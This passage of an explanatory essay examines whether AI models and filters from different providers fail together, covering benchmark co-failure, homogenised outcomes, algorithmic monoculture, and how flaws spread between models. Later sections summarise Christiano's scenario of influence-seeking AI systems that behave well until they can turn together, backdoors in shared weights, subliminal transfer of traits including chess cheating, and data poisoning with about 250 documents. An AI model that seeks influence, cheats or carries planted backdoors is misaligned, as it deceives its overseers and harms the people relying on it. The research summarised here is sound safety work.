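| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

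The last two rows use the same science questions, with and without the answer options. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Removing the options rules out these lucky picks. Chen found that accuracy also fell from 66% to 51% among the models that took both versions, so the smaller pool of models isn't the only reason for the change.

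The free-response figure is also uncertain because five AI models graded the answers by majority vote, and AI graders may share errors too. The co-failure rate was 3.8% if one grader's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and 24.1% if all five had to approve.

When the pharmacist asks an assistant whether anything is wrong with a drug, the task resembles a free-response question, because the assistant has to mention the drug's recall without seeing a list of options. Multiple-choice tests, including the two that Kim and colleagues used, may therefore understate how often every assistant in a group would omit the recall.

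Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main result is based on 17 joint failures in one set of problems. The programming test, the one least like mathematics, adds only five. The direction of the result is plausible, since any item that is hard for every model will push the co-failure rate above the pairwise prediction, but the size of the excess is much less certain.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the joint failures?

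If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong, and the models appear to have made the same mistake. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one example, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, and the answer key gives nine instead of six.

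Automatic grading can have the same effect. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes an algebra problem whose answer key adds a stray comma to the correct answer, half the square root of x, so a program that compares answers character by character will reject every correct response. The paper cites earlier work that found mistaken labels and formatting errors in up to 5–10% of questions in mathematics benchmarks. Chen's co-failure rate of 5.2% falls within that range.

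One would also expect to find faulty answer keys among the questions that all models miss. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), reviewers checked questions that a statistical method had flagged as suspicious and found real flaws in up to 84% of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an ambiguous question on which 107 of 134 models, including all the strongest ones, chose the more natural reading, while the answer key followed the other.

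But many shared failures are genuine. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, reviewers checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The answer key was wrong for two of them, and the rest were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions the models hadn't seen.

Chen doesn't report checking the 17 mathematics problems for faulty keys or grading. If ten had such faults, the remaining seven would be about the number predicted from pairwise correlation, although that prediction would also fall a little because faulty questions raise the correlations. Ten out of 330 is 3%, well within the error rates that *ASyMOB* cites.

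Chen's scores are another reason to suspect strict grading. The best model in the pool solved only 83.6% of the problems, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported in January 2025 that its R1 model scored 97.3% on the full set. Chen excluded models that reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the gap, but strict grading could explain some of it.

His programming test is more reliable in this respect. He kept only problems for which his grader accepted a known correct solution, which rules out the simplest kind of grading error. All 18 models still failed five of the 63 problems. Wrong answer keys could therefore explain much of the excess in the mathematics result, but they probably aren't the only reason models fail together.

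### Finding models that err differently

A company's name is a poor guide to which models err differently, so researchers have looked for better predictors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models err together from the way they write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program.

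Compression programs save space by reusing patterns they have already met, so two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

distance = (C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text takes 1,000 bytes alone and both take 1,600 together, the distance is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. Identical texts score close to 0 and unrelated ones close to 1. Two models can seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not explain. The remainder reflects how a model arranges its text. They measured differences in meaning separately.

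They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks, five times each, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Because some wrong answers are especially plausible, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question match anyway. This baseline is fairer than the random choice that Kim and colleagues used.

Tieman and Markou found that models failed together less often when they composed text differently. With accuracy and differences in meaning held constant, the correlation between differences in composition and joint failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict joint failure when only accuracy was held constant (−0.019, interval −0.108 to 0.070). Two assistants can therefore express different ideas in ordinary conversation and still get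 the same facts wrong.

The correlation of −0.216 is weak, and it depends on the shuffling step. Without shuffling, models with more distant texts failed together slightly more often. The two kinds of difference also overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. Still, the relationship is large enough to matter across many pairs. The most differently composed pairs exceeded the baseline for shared wrong answers by about half as much as the most similar pairs did, but they still exceeded it. The study covers only pairs, so it can't show how often larger groups all fail.

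Models from the same company don't always make the most similar mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and the larger Qwen's errors were more like Gemma's than like the smaller Qwen's. The experiment also had a second model review the first model's verdicts. Replacing the first verdict with the second raised accuracy by 10 points in the arrangement where the two models' errors differed most, and by 3 points where they differed least. There were only six arrangements, so this is suggestive at best.

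### How far benchmarks resemble inboxes

Together, these studies are strong evidence that models from different companies make correlated errors. They used different tasks, models and measures, and each found far more agreement than independent errors would produce. They provide much less evidence about how large the correlation is in a product that sorts mail.

Benchmark designers choose questions that are hard for models, while most mail is easy to classify. The studies also tested models on their own, whereas a mail provider combines a model with sender records, blocklists and the user's own history. These additions may make two providers' errors less alike if the data differ, or more alike if both buy the same blocklist. None of the tests involved anyone trying to make the models fail.

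As a rough illustration, suppose two filters each lose 1% of genuine messages and their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's models. Both would then lose the same message about 0.4% of the time, some 40 times as often as independent filters. That would correspond to a β of about 0.4, though the true value could be far higher or lower.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), which compared how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign emails during the 2020 US election and found that they behaved quite differently. Outlook marked 96% of emails from candidates on the left and 81% of those from the right as spam. Its filtering hardly changed when users moved these emails back to the inbox, while Gmail's did change.

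These differences show that large mail providers don't all filter email the same way. But the published spam rates don't show how often all three blocked the same email, and it is debatable whether blocking a campaign email is an error. To test for shared errors, researchers could send identical, clearly wanted messages to accounts at several providers and record which ones went missing at every provider. For search engines, they could record which known pages none of them returned.

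### Why mixing models can still help

Most of the discouraging results concern voting. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, a majority vote did about 10 percentage points worse on average than the group's best model, because weaker models outvoted it.

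Voting works better among models of similar accuracy. When Chen compared three such models with three answers from the best model, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. The mixed group's errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. It scored higher in all 60 ways he divided the data, though its advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain on the mathematics problems.

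Results for programming are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed together less than programs from one model, and using different models helped far more than changing the prompt or the programming language. But voting gained less than half of what it would have if failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites another experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. As with Knight and Leveson's students, redundancy helped even though the failures were not independent.

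Mixing assistants looks much better for receiving warnings, because the pharmacist can ring the manufacturer if even one assistant reports a recall. In the Colombian study, the best of the 15 models missed 9.5% of the questions, while only 1.6% were missed by all 15. In Chen's mathematics test, the best of the 67 models missed 16.4% of the problems, and 5.2% were missed by all 67. The pharmacist also gets more false alarms, however, because each extra assistant may report recalls that don't exist.

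She will use two or three assistants rather than 67, so it matters which ones she combines. In Kohli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 32.4% of items. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both wrong on about 23%, but Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout were both wrong on only about 14%, even though Scout alone was slightly less accurate than Claude. Gemini and Scout were an unusually good match among the 36 possible pairs, and part of their advantage may be luck that wouldn't carry over to other questions.

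## Can the same sender be shut out by every provider?

Yes, and the filters' average error rates would not reveal it. Suppose three providers each send everything from 5% of legitimate senders to junk or quarantine. The 5% could be different senders at each provider or the same ones. If they are the same and include the drug manufacturer, the pharmacist won't get its recall notice, however many of the three providers she uses, and resending it is unlikely to help.

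### Measuring who is shut out

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation: the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it with a ratio:

ratio = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / share expected if failures were independent

If failures are independent, the expected share of people who fail everywhere is the product of the individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means the observed share matches this, and a higher ratio means more people fail everywhere than independence predicts. The table applies this ratio to 100,000 legitimate senders.

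| | Three independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Senders that each provider misfiles | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Senders that at least one provider misfiles | about 14,260 | 5,000 |
| Senders that all three misfile | 12.5 | 5,000 |
| Ratio | 1 | 400 |

Each provider's error rate is the same in both columns. With a shared filter, more than 9,000 senders avoid trouble they would otherwise have had with at least one provider, but 5,000 have no provider that delivers their mail normally.

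The ratio should be read alongside the number of people affected. If the shared filter improved and misfiled only 1% of senders, the ratio would rise to 10,000, while the number shut out everywhere would fall to 1,000. Bommasani and colleagues chose a relative measure so that a system's high accuracy would not hide the few people it always fails. For the pharmacist, the numerator is more useful, which is the co-failure rate counted in senders instead of messages.

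### Does sharing components cause it?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share training data fail the same people. In one experiment, they used American census records to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. Either all three models learned from the same people's records or each learned from a different sample. Across several datasets and types of model, sharing training data generally raised the ratio. The error rates barely changed, so an accuracy test would not have shown the effect.

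The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. So a provider could check whether its filter treats small companies or foreign senders fairly on average and still miss one manufacturer whose mail every provider blocks.

The results for foundation models were mixed. The researchers built models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either by adapting an existing image model called CLIP or by training new ones from scratch. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that these models had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped to avoid.

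Training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning the whole model, for both images and text. In the text experiments, a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights did about as well as full fine-tuning.

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards, and those in each experiment did different tasks, whereas two mail filters do the same task. Still, the results are a reason not to infer too much from a shared foundation model. Two filters adapted from the same model may misfile different senders, and two unrelated filters may misfile the same senders if both were trained on the same small collection of spam complaints.

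### Commercial products and hiring systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analyses eleven tests from 2020 to 2022, each comparing three commercial services at recognising spoken commands, facial expressions or the mood of a review. In every test, all three services failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The published error rates imply that these shared failures were between about 3 times (for film reviews) and about 260 times (for one set of spoken commands) as frequent as independence predicts. In that set of commands, the best service misunderstood 1.9% of recordings and all three misunderstood 1.0%, so the other two services also failed on about half of the recordings that the best one misunderstood.

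Improving a service did little to reduce the errors that all the services shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service improved by 2.5 percentage points on a set of Chinese reviews. It corrected 78 errors on reviews that both competitors also got wrong, but made 78 new errors of the same kind, so the number of reviews that all three misjudged did not fall. Across all the improvements in the study, items that both competitors failed on made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only about 10% of the gain. A mail provider can likewise report a better filter every year without helping the senders that every provider shuts out.

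Some of the items were difficult, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The three services were more likely to all fail on facial expressions that people disagreed about. But they also failed together on some faces that people found easy to read. Toups and colleagues estimated that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

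They also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists erred together more than the models did, so replacing AI with people does not guarantee different mistakes. The dermatologists' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin tone, but the models erred together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and slightly less often on the lightest.

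All of these systems predate the current generation of models, and the results come from standard test collections, not everyday use. The best evidence from a system in real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, covering 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, a pymetrics model used applicants' game results to recommend them or not, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone it did not recommend.

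Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If they had done so independently and at the same rate for every position, only about 3% of these people would have got none. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, compared with roughly 0.02% by the same calculation. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline using each position's rejection rate, and the actual share of people with no recommendation exceeded it for every number of applications.

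In rare cases, the same model assessed an applicant at two companies. More often, different models similarly weighted the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. The same could happen if two mail providers ran different filters on one shared record of a sender's past behaviour.

The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were turned down everywhere about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from having a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, and several employers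 may turn down the same person because she is unsuited to all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of ability. The same problem arises with email, where every provider should block a persistent scammer, so a high ratio is only evidence of a problem if the senders are known to be legitimate.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models, so none was shut out completely. But an applicant choosing among jobs similar to those she had already sought would need 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. Applicants can keep applying, but a drug manufacturer can't add another mailbox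 to the two that the pharmacist already has.

### Can a more accurate shared algorithm make everyone worse off?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms can fail to gain from adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, even when nothing unusual happens and nobody attacks the algorithm.

In the basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in a random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor, which sells the same list to both. Every ranking contains random errors, but the vendor's is more accurate on average.

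In this example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 if the ranking is a firm's own, and by 2.15 if it is the vendor's. This is the Mallows model, one of the kinds of random error that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's 59%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

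| | The other firm ranks candidates itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks candidates itself | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 1.233. They would have got 1.241 if both had kept their own rankings.

The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the list because the first is gone, and the list's mistakes affect both choices. Using its own ranking gives the second firm a separate chance of spotting a good candidate whom the algorithm has underrated. In the example, it gets 1.000 on average from the shared list and 1.032 from its own, less accurate ranking. But a firm doesn't know in advance whether it will choose second, and the algorithm is worth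 more to the firm that chooses first.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. This makes an independent ranking valuable. Second, a firm choosing second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then more likely to be left. When both conditions hold, the vendor's algorithm can be just accurate enough for each firm to want it, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence.

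The loss may be small. It is less than 1% in the example above and about 4% in a case Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, which has a different kind of error. Under one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference apart from the effect of its accuracy. With some kinds of error and 15 candidates, firms do better by sharing a ranking than by using separate, equally accurate ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

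### Mail and search do not work like hiring

The firms in this argument compete for the same people, so once one firm has hired the best candidate, the other can't. Mail providers don't compete for messages in this way, because a recall notice that reaches one mailbox can still reach another. If every provider adopts a more accurate shared filter, each loses fewer genuine messages. The providers are then better off as a group of businesses, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox does not apply to them.

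Someone who uses two providers can be safer with two worse filters than with one better filter that both providers share. Suppose the shared filter loses 1% of warnings. Two independent filters that each lose 5% would both lose the same warning only 0.25% of the time, so the pharmacist would miss fewer warnings. Each provider would still have good reason to buy the better filter, since most of its customers judge it by a single mailbox. Separately built filters rarely err independently, so the real advantage would be smaller and could disappear.

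This difference also makes a defence of monoculture in hiring weaker when applied to email. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one, whether firms use one algorithm or many. They accept that if firms instead hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one, but they set this case aside because it would require more jobs. An inbox has no fixed number of places, and a filter typically delivers any message that scores as safe enough. Different filters can therefore reduce the number of legitimate senders who are shut out everywhere, but they also give scammers more chances. If three independent filters each let through 1% of scams, about 3% of scams will reach at least one of the three mailboxes.

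Search services have a limited number of useful places, since few people look beyond the first page of results. Unlike a job candidate, who can take only one job, a web page can take the top place on every service. Three services that show ten links each have room for 30 different pages. If they share an index and rank it in the same way, they all show the same ten, and the other 20 pages are left off the first page. The same applies to AI answers that draw on a handful of sources.

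### What could create a shared blind spot?

A copied reputation score is one likely cause. Suppose one vendor wrongly marks the manufacturer's address as a source of spam, and a second vendor uses the first one's list as evidence. A hospital administrator who checks both will see what look like two independent judgements. If the first vendor also uses the second's list as evidence, a corrected error may return, because each list supports the other. In the earlier example of the wrongly blocklisted server, a single bad entry caused the block, and the server's owner could ask for its removal.

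A sender may also be shut out because filters have too little information about it. According to Hedden and Raghavan, a real weakness of monoculture is that a single algorithm tends to favour candidates it has more information about, and so gathers less information about the others. Email could have a similar problem. If no provider delivers a new sender's messages to the inbox, few recipients will reply to them or mark them as safe, and the sender can't build the record it needs to reach the inbox. If providers used different filters, one might deliver the messages and collect the missing evidence, but the other providers would benefit only if they received it.

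Rare languages and unusual writing styles could cause shared errors similarly. Most training collections probably contain few genuine safety notices in Faroese, so filters from different companies may all be bad at recognizing them. A blunt message from an engineer who has never written to a pharmacist before may also look more like phishing than a polished newsletter does. In the dermatology test, models from different developers had the most trouble with dark skin, which makes shared errors of this kind plausible but is not evidence about mail.

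The evidence is more direct for text written by AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025, tested whether language models prefer such text to human writing. A person and five models each described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models then had to choose between the human description and an AI one, seeing each pair in both orders. For products, every model chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose it 36% of the time, so the models' preference doesn't simply reflect better writing.

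Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices and found that all five models largely shared a preference for AI text. This could put a human writer at a disadvantage with every assistant at once, whereas if each model favoured only its own writing, a page that did badly with one assistant might do well with another. There was no clear sign of such self-preference. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and the test would very probably have detected an advantage of five points.

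The order of the descriptions also had a large effect. In the runs that recorded it, the typical model decided about 40% of items by position, choosing the first text both times or the second text both times. Żatuchin found no sign that this hid a preference for a model's own text. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he is also affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI. He discusses a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that models favoured passages they had written. Those passages also repeated the answer the model would have given anyway, so the models may have favoured them more for that agreement than for their style.

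The five models, which included the now-old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between two descriptions of the same thing. A spam filter doesn't make that choice, and it might treat AI-written text as suspicious if scammers use a lot of it, so the result is more relevant to assistants that rank messages or pick sources. If the manufacturer's safety officer writes the recall notice herself and a distributor has AI polish its sales email, several assistants could rank the sales email higher. If she knew her wording was the problem, she could have a model rewrite the notice, and that one version might do better with all of them because the preference for AI-written text seems to be shared.

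## Could one hidden flaw or one attack affect several providers' models?

A single hidden flaw can affect several providers if they run copies of the same model. Flaws can also pass between different companies' models through training data, but in most experiments they transfer in a much weaker form, if at all. Cutting one person off from information across several services would take more than a shared flaw, because the models would also have to single that person out, act consistently and go unnoticed.

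These would be directed failures, to which correlations measured on accidental errors are a poor guide.

### Christiano's account of correlated failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how many AI systems could stop serving people at about the same time. In his account, training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might be aimed at gaining influence. A system with that aim and a good understanding of its situation would score well, because doing a job well tends to bring more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour might not weed it out, since appearing well behaved also brings influence.

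Such systems would look useful and harmless for a long time. Their incentives would change once people had automated so much that they could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". He expects this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock, which would make conditions less familiar for the rest and cause more of them to fail.

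In this account, the systems turn at about the same time even if they don't share a model or exchange messages, because the same change in circumstances gives each of them the same reason to turn.

This risk depends on whether training would produce influence-seeking systems at all. Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence and few match what its developers intend. But training changes behaviour gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. The essay is an argument about what could happen and contains no measurements.

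Most of its discussion of communication is in the first half, which does not depend on influence-seeking systems. Christiano argues there that machine learning makes measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping her find out what is true, and reducing her feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing her knowledge. He expects that law enforcement will eventually suppress complaints, advisers will manipulate investors, and legislation will undermine people's ability to perceive problems.

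The argument applies fairly easily to email and messaging providers, though Christiano does not discuss them. If a company trains its assistant on how satisfied users are, the assistant may learn to give the pharmacist short, reassuring summaries. Several companies that train on similar measures could get the same result without sharing any supplier.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is present wherever a provider deploys them. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Providers' tests will miss it unless they include the trigger. If the trigger were the name of the recalled drug, β for that one failure could be 1 across every assistant that runs on the model.

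Sharing a model also has an advantage, because once one provider discovers the flaw, the supplier can correct it for all of them. Separately built models would each need their own investigation. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, which may take a long time if the error is silent.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Distillation could also carry a flaw between companies. The surprising evidence on this comes from research on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the procedure:

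1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the owl, although it was given only numbers. In one of Feng and colleagues' own tests, students were trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student named the cat 87% of the time when training changed only a very small add-on to its weights, but 3% of the time when training adjusted all its weights.

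*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the preference passed from teacher to student when the two shared a base model. It did not pass between different base models, for instance from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recount. A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that a small change d gives the teacher its trait. For any prompt, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

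step = η JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of this step with d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument does not hold for a student that starts from other weights, because it has a different J and differs from the teacher by much more than d. Even with a shared start, the argument covers only the direction of the step and does not guarantee that the trait will appear.

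Because a fondness for owls is harmless and simple, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on about 90,000 of its number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students never answered in French when a prompt had no woman's name, but did so on 23.5% of prompts that had one, compared with 95.5% for the teachers.

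For this result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word, part of a word or number) instead of its finished text. A student trained only on finished text needed 4.5 million sequences and reached 17% at best. In another test, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game produced number sequences. Students trained on its next-token probabilities for those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both tests, the teacher and student had the same base model.

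Training on more of a teacher model's outputs can also make its hidden traits easier to detect in the student. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers preferences for 16 different animals. The intended animal stood out from the alternatives in two cases after 1,000 examples and in 14 after 40,000. When they instead gave the teacher an "evil" instruction, the share of unsafe answers from students rose from 10.7% after 10,000 examples to 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A company that tested a small trial batch of another model's outputs could therefore miss a trait that would emerge from the full dataset.

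Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues later produced it with full training, but they needed orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on does. Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA. LoRA therefore doesn't seem necessary, but the effect clearly depends on training details that outsiders rarely know.

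### Does a different base model prevent transfer?

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with models from different companies, using a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron scored 9.5% at counting letters, about the same as a control student's 9.3%. It was able to learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. The same kind of data had raised accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% when the student shared the teacher's base model.

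Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students from small models. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students. The first four rows compare versions of one small model, Pythia, and the last pairs Pythia with a different model, OLMo.

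| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

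Transfer can happen without a shared starting point, but the effect was typically small. The strongest transfer between different models often came after very long training, which also made the student models worse at ordinary language.

The results were less reassuring when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the closest comparison, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Much of this signal came from the animal names themselves, because the teacher gave them a higher probability even where they didn't appear in the text. In one pair of different-sized models, removing those names from the calculation eliminated almost all of the effect.

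Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that referred to the subject of that preference. Student models from other families still acquired it. Later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. Inspecting the data would have given some protection in that case, but it would not reveal a preference for owls passed on through lists of numbers.

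Different releases from one model family fall somewhere between copies of the same model and models from different families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared two variants of OLMo 3, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. For each of ten traits, they extracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that produces the trait. One variant's vector helped to predict text that the other had written under the influence of the trait. This worked even for number sequences, though less well. The result contrasted with what they found for models from different families. The evidence is indirect, because the test measured how predictable the text was, not whether a model trained on it picked up the trait. But it is a reason not to treat two versions of Claude or Gemini as unrelated.

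### What this means for a model refined on another company's outputs

The obvious commercial case is Apple, which refined four of its models using Gemini's outputs, according to an Apple executive quoted by MacRumors. Whether a hidden trait in Gemini could have reached Siri depends partly on where Apple's base model came from, which has not been disclosed. If Apple built it independently, the experiments suggest that a trait hidden in finished text would transfer faintly or not at all. If it came from Gemini, the results for models with a shared base would apply.

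The risk also depends on whether Google supplied finished text or probabilities, and neither company has said which Apple used. Probabilities carry more information, and having a different base model seems to give less protection against traits passed on through them. Apple's later training may also have weakened or removed any trait that was passed on. All of this assumes that Gemini has a hidden trait of this kind, and there is no evidence that it does.

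A flaw can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through the visible content of the training text, without any hidden signal. If the teacher's answers about medicines tend to leave out recalls, a student trained to imitate them will tend to leave out recalls too, whatever base model it was built on. Reviewers can look for this in the training text, although an omission is harder to spot than a false statement.

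Some distillation may also be secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic is an interested party, and it described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. If it is right, someone who chose a model from one of these companies as an independent check on Claude would have relied on a partial imitation of Claude. Claude's hidden traits would probably have transferred only weakly if the companies used their own base models, but its visible habits could have transferred easily.

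### Poisoned training data

Two otherwise unconnected models may have learned from the same web pages. An attacker who controls some of those pages can try to plant a backdoor in both models, a technique called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an impractical amount of text to control.

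Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish when the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

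The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

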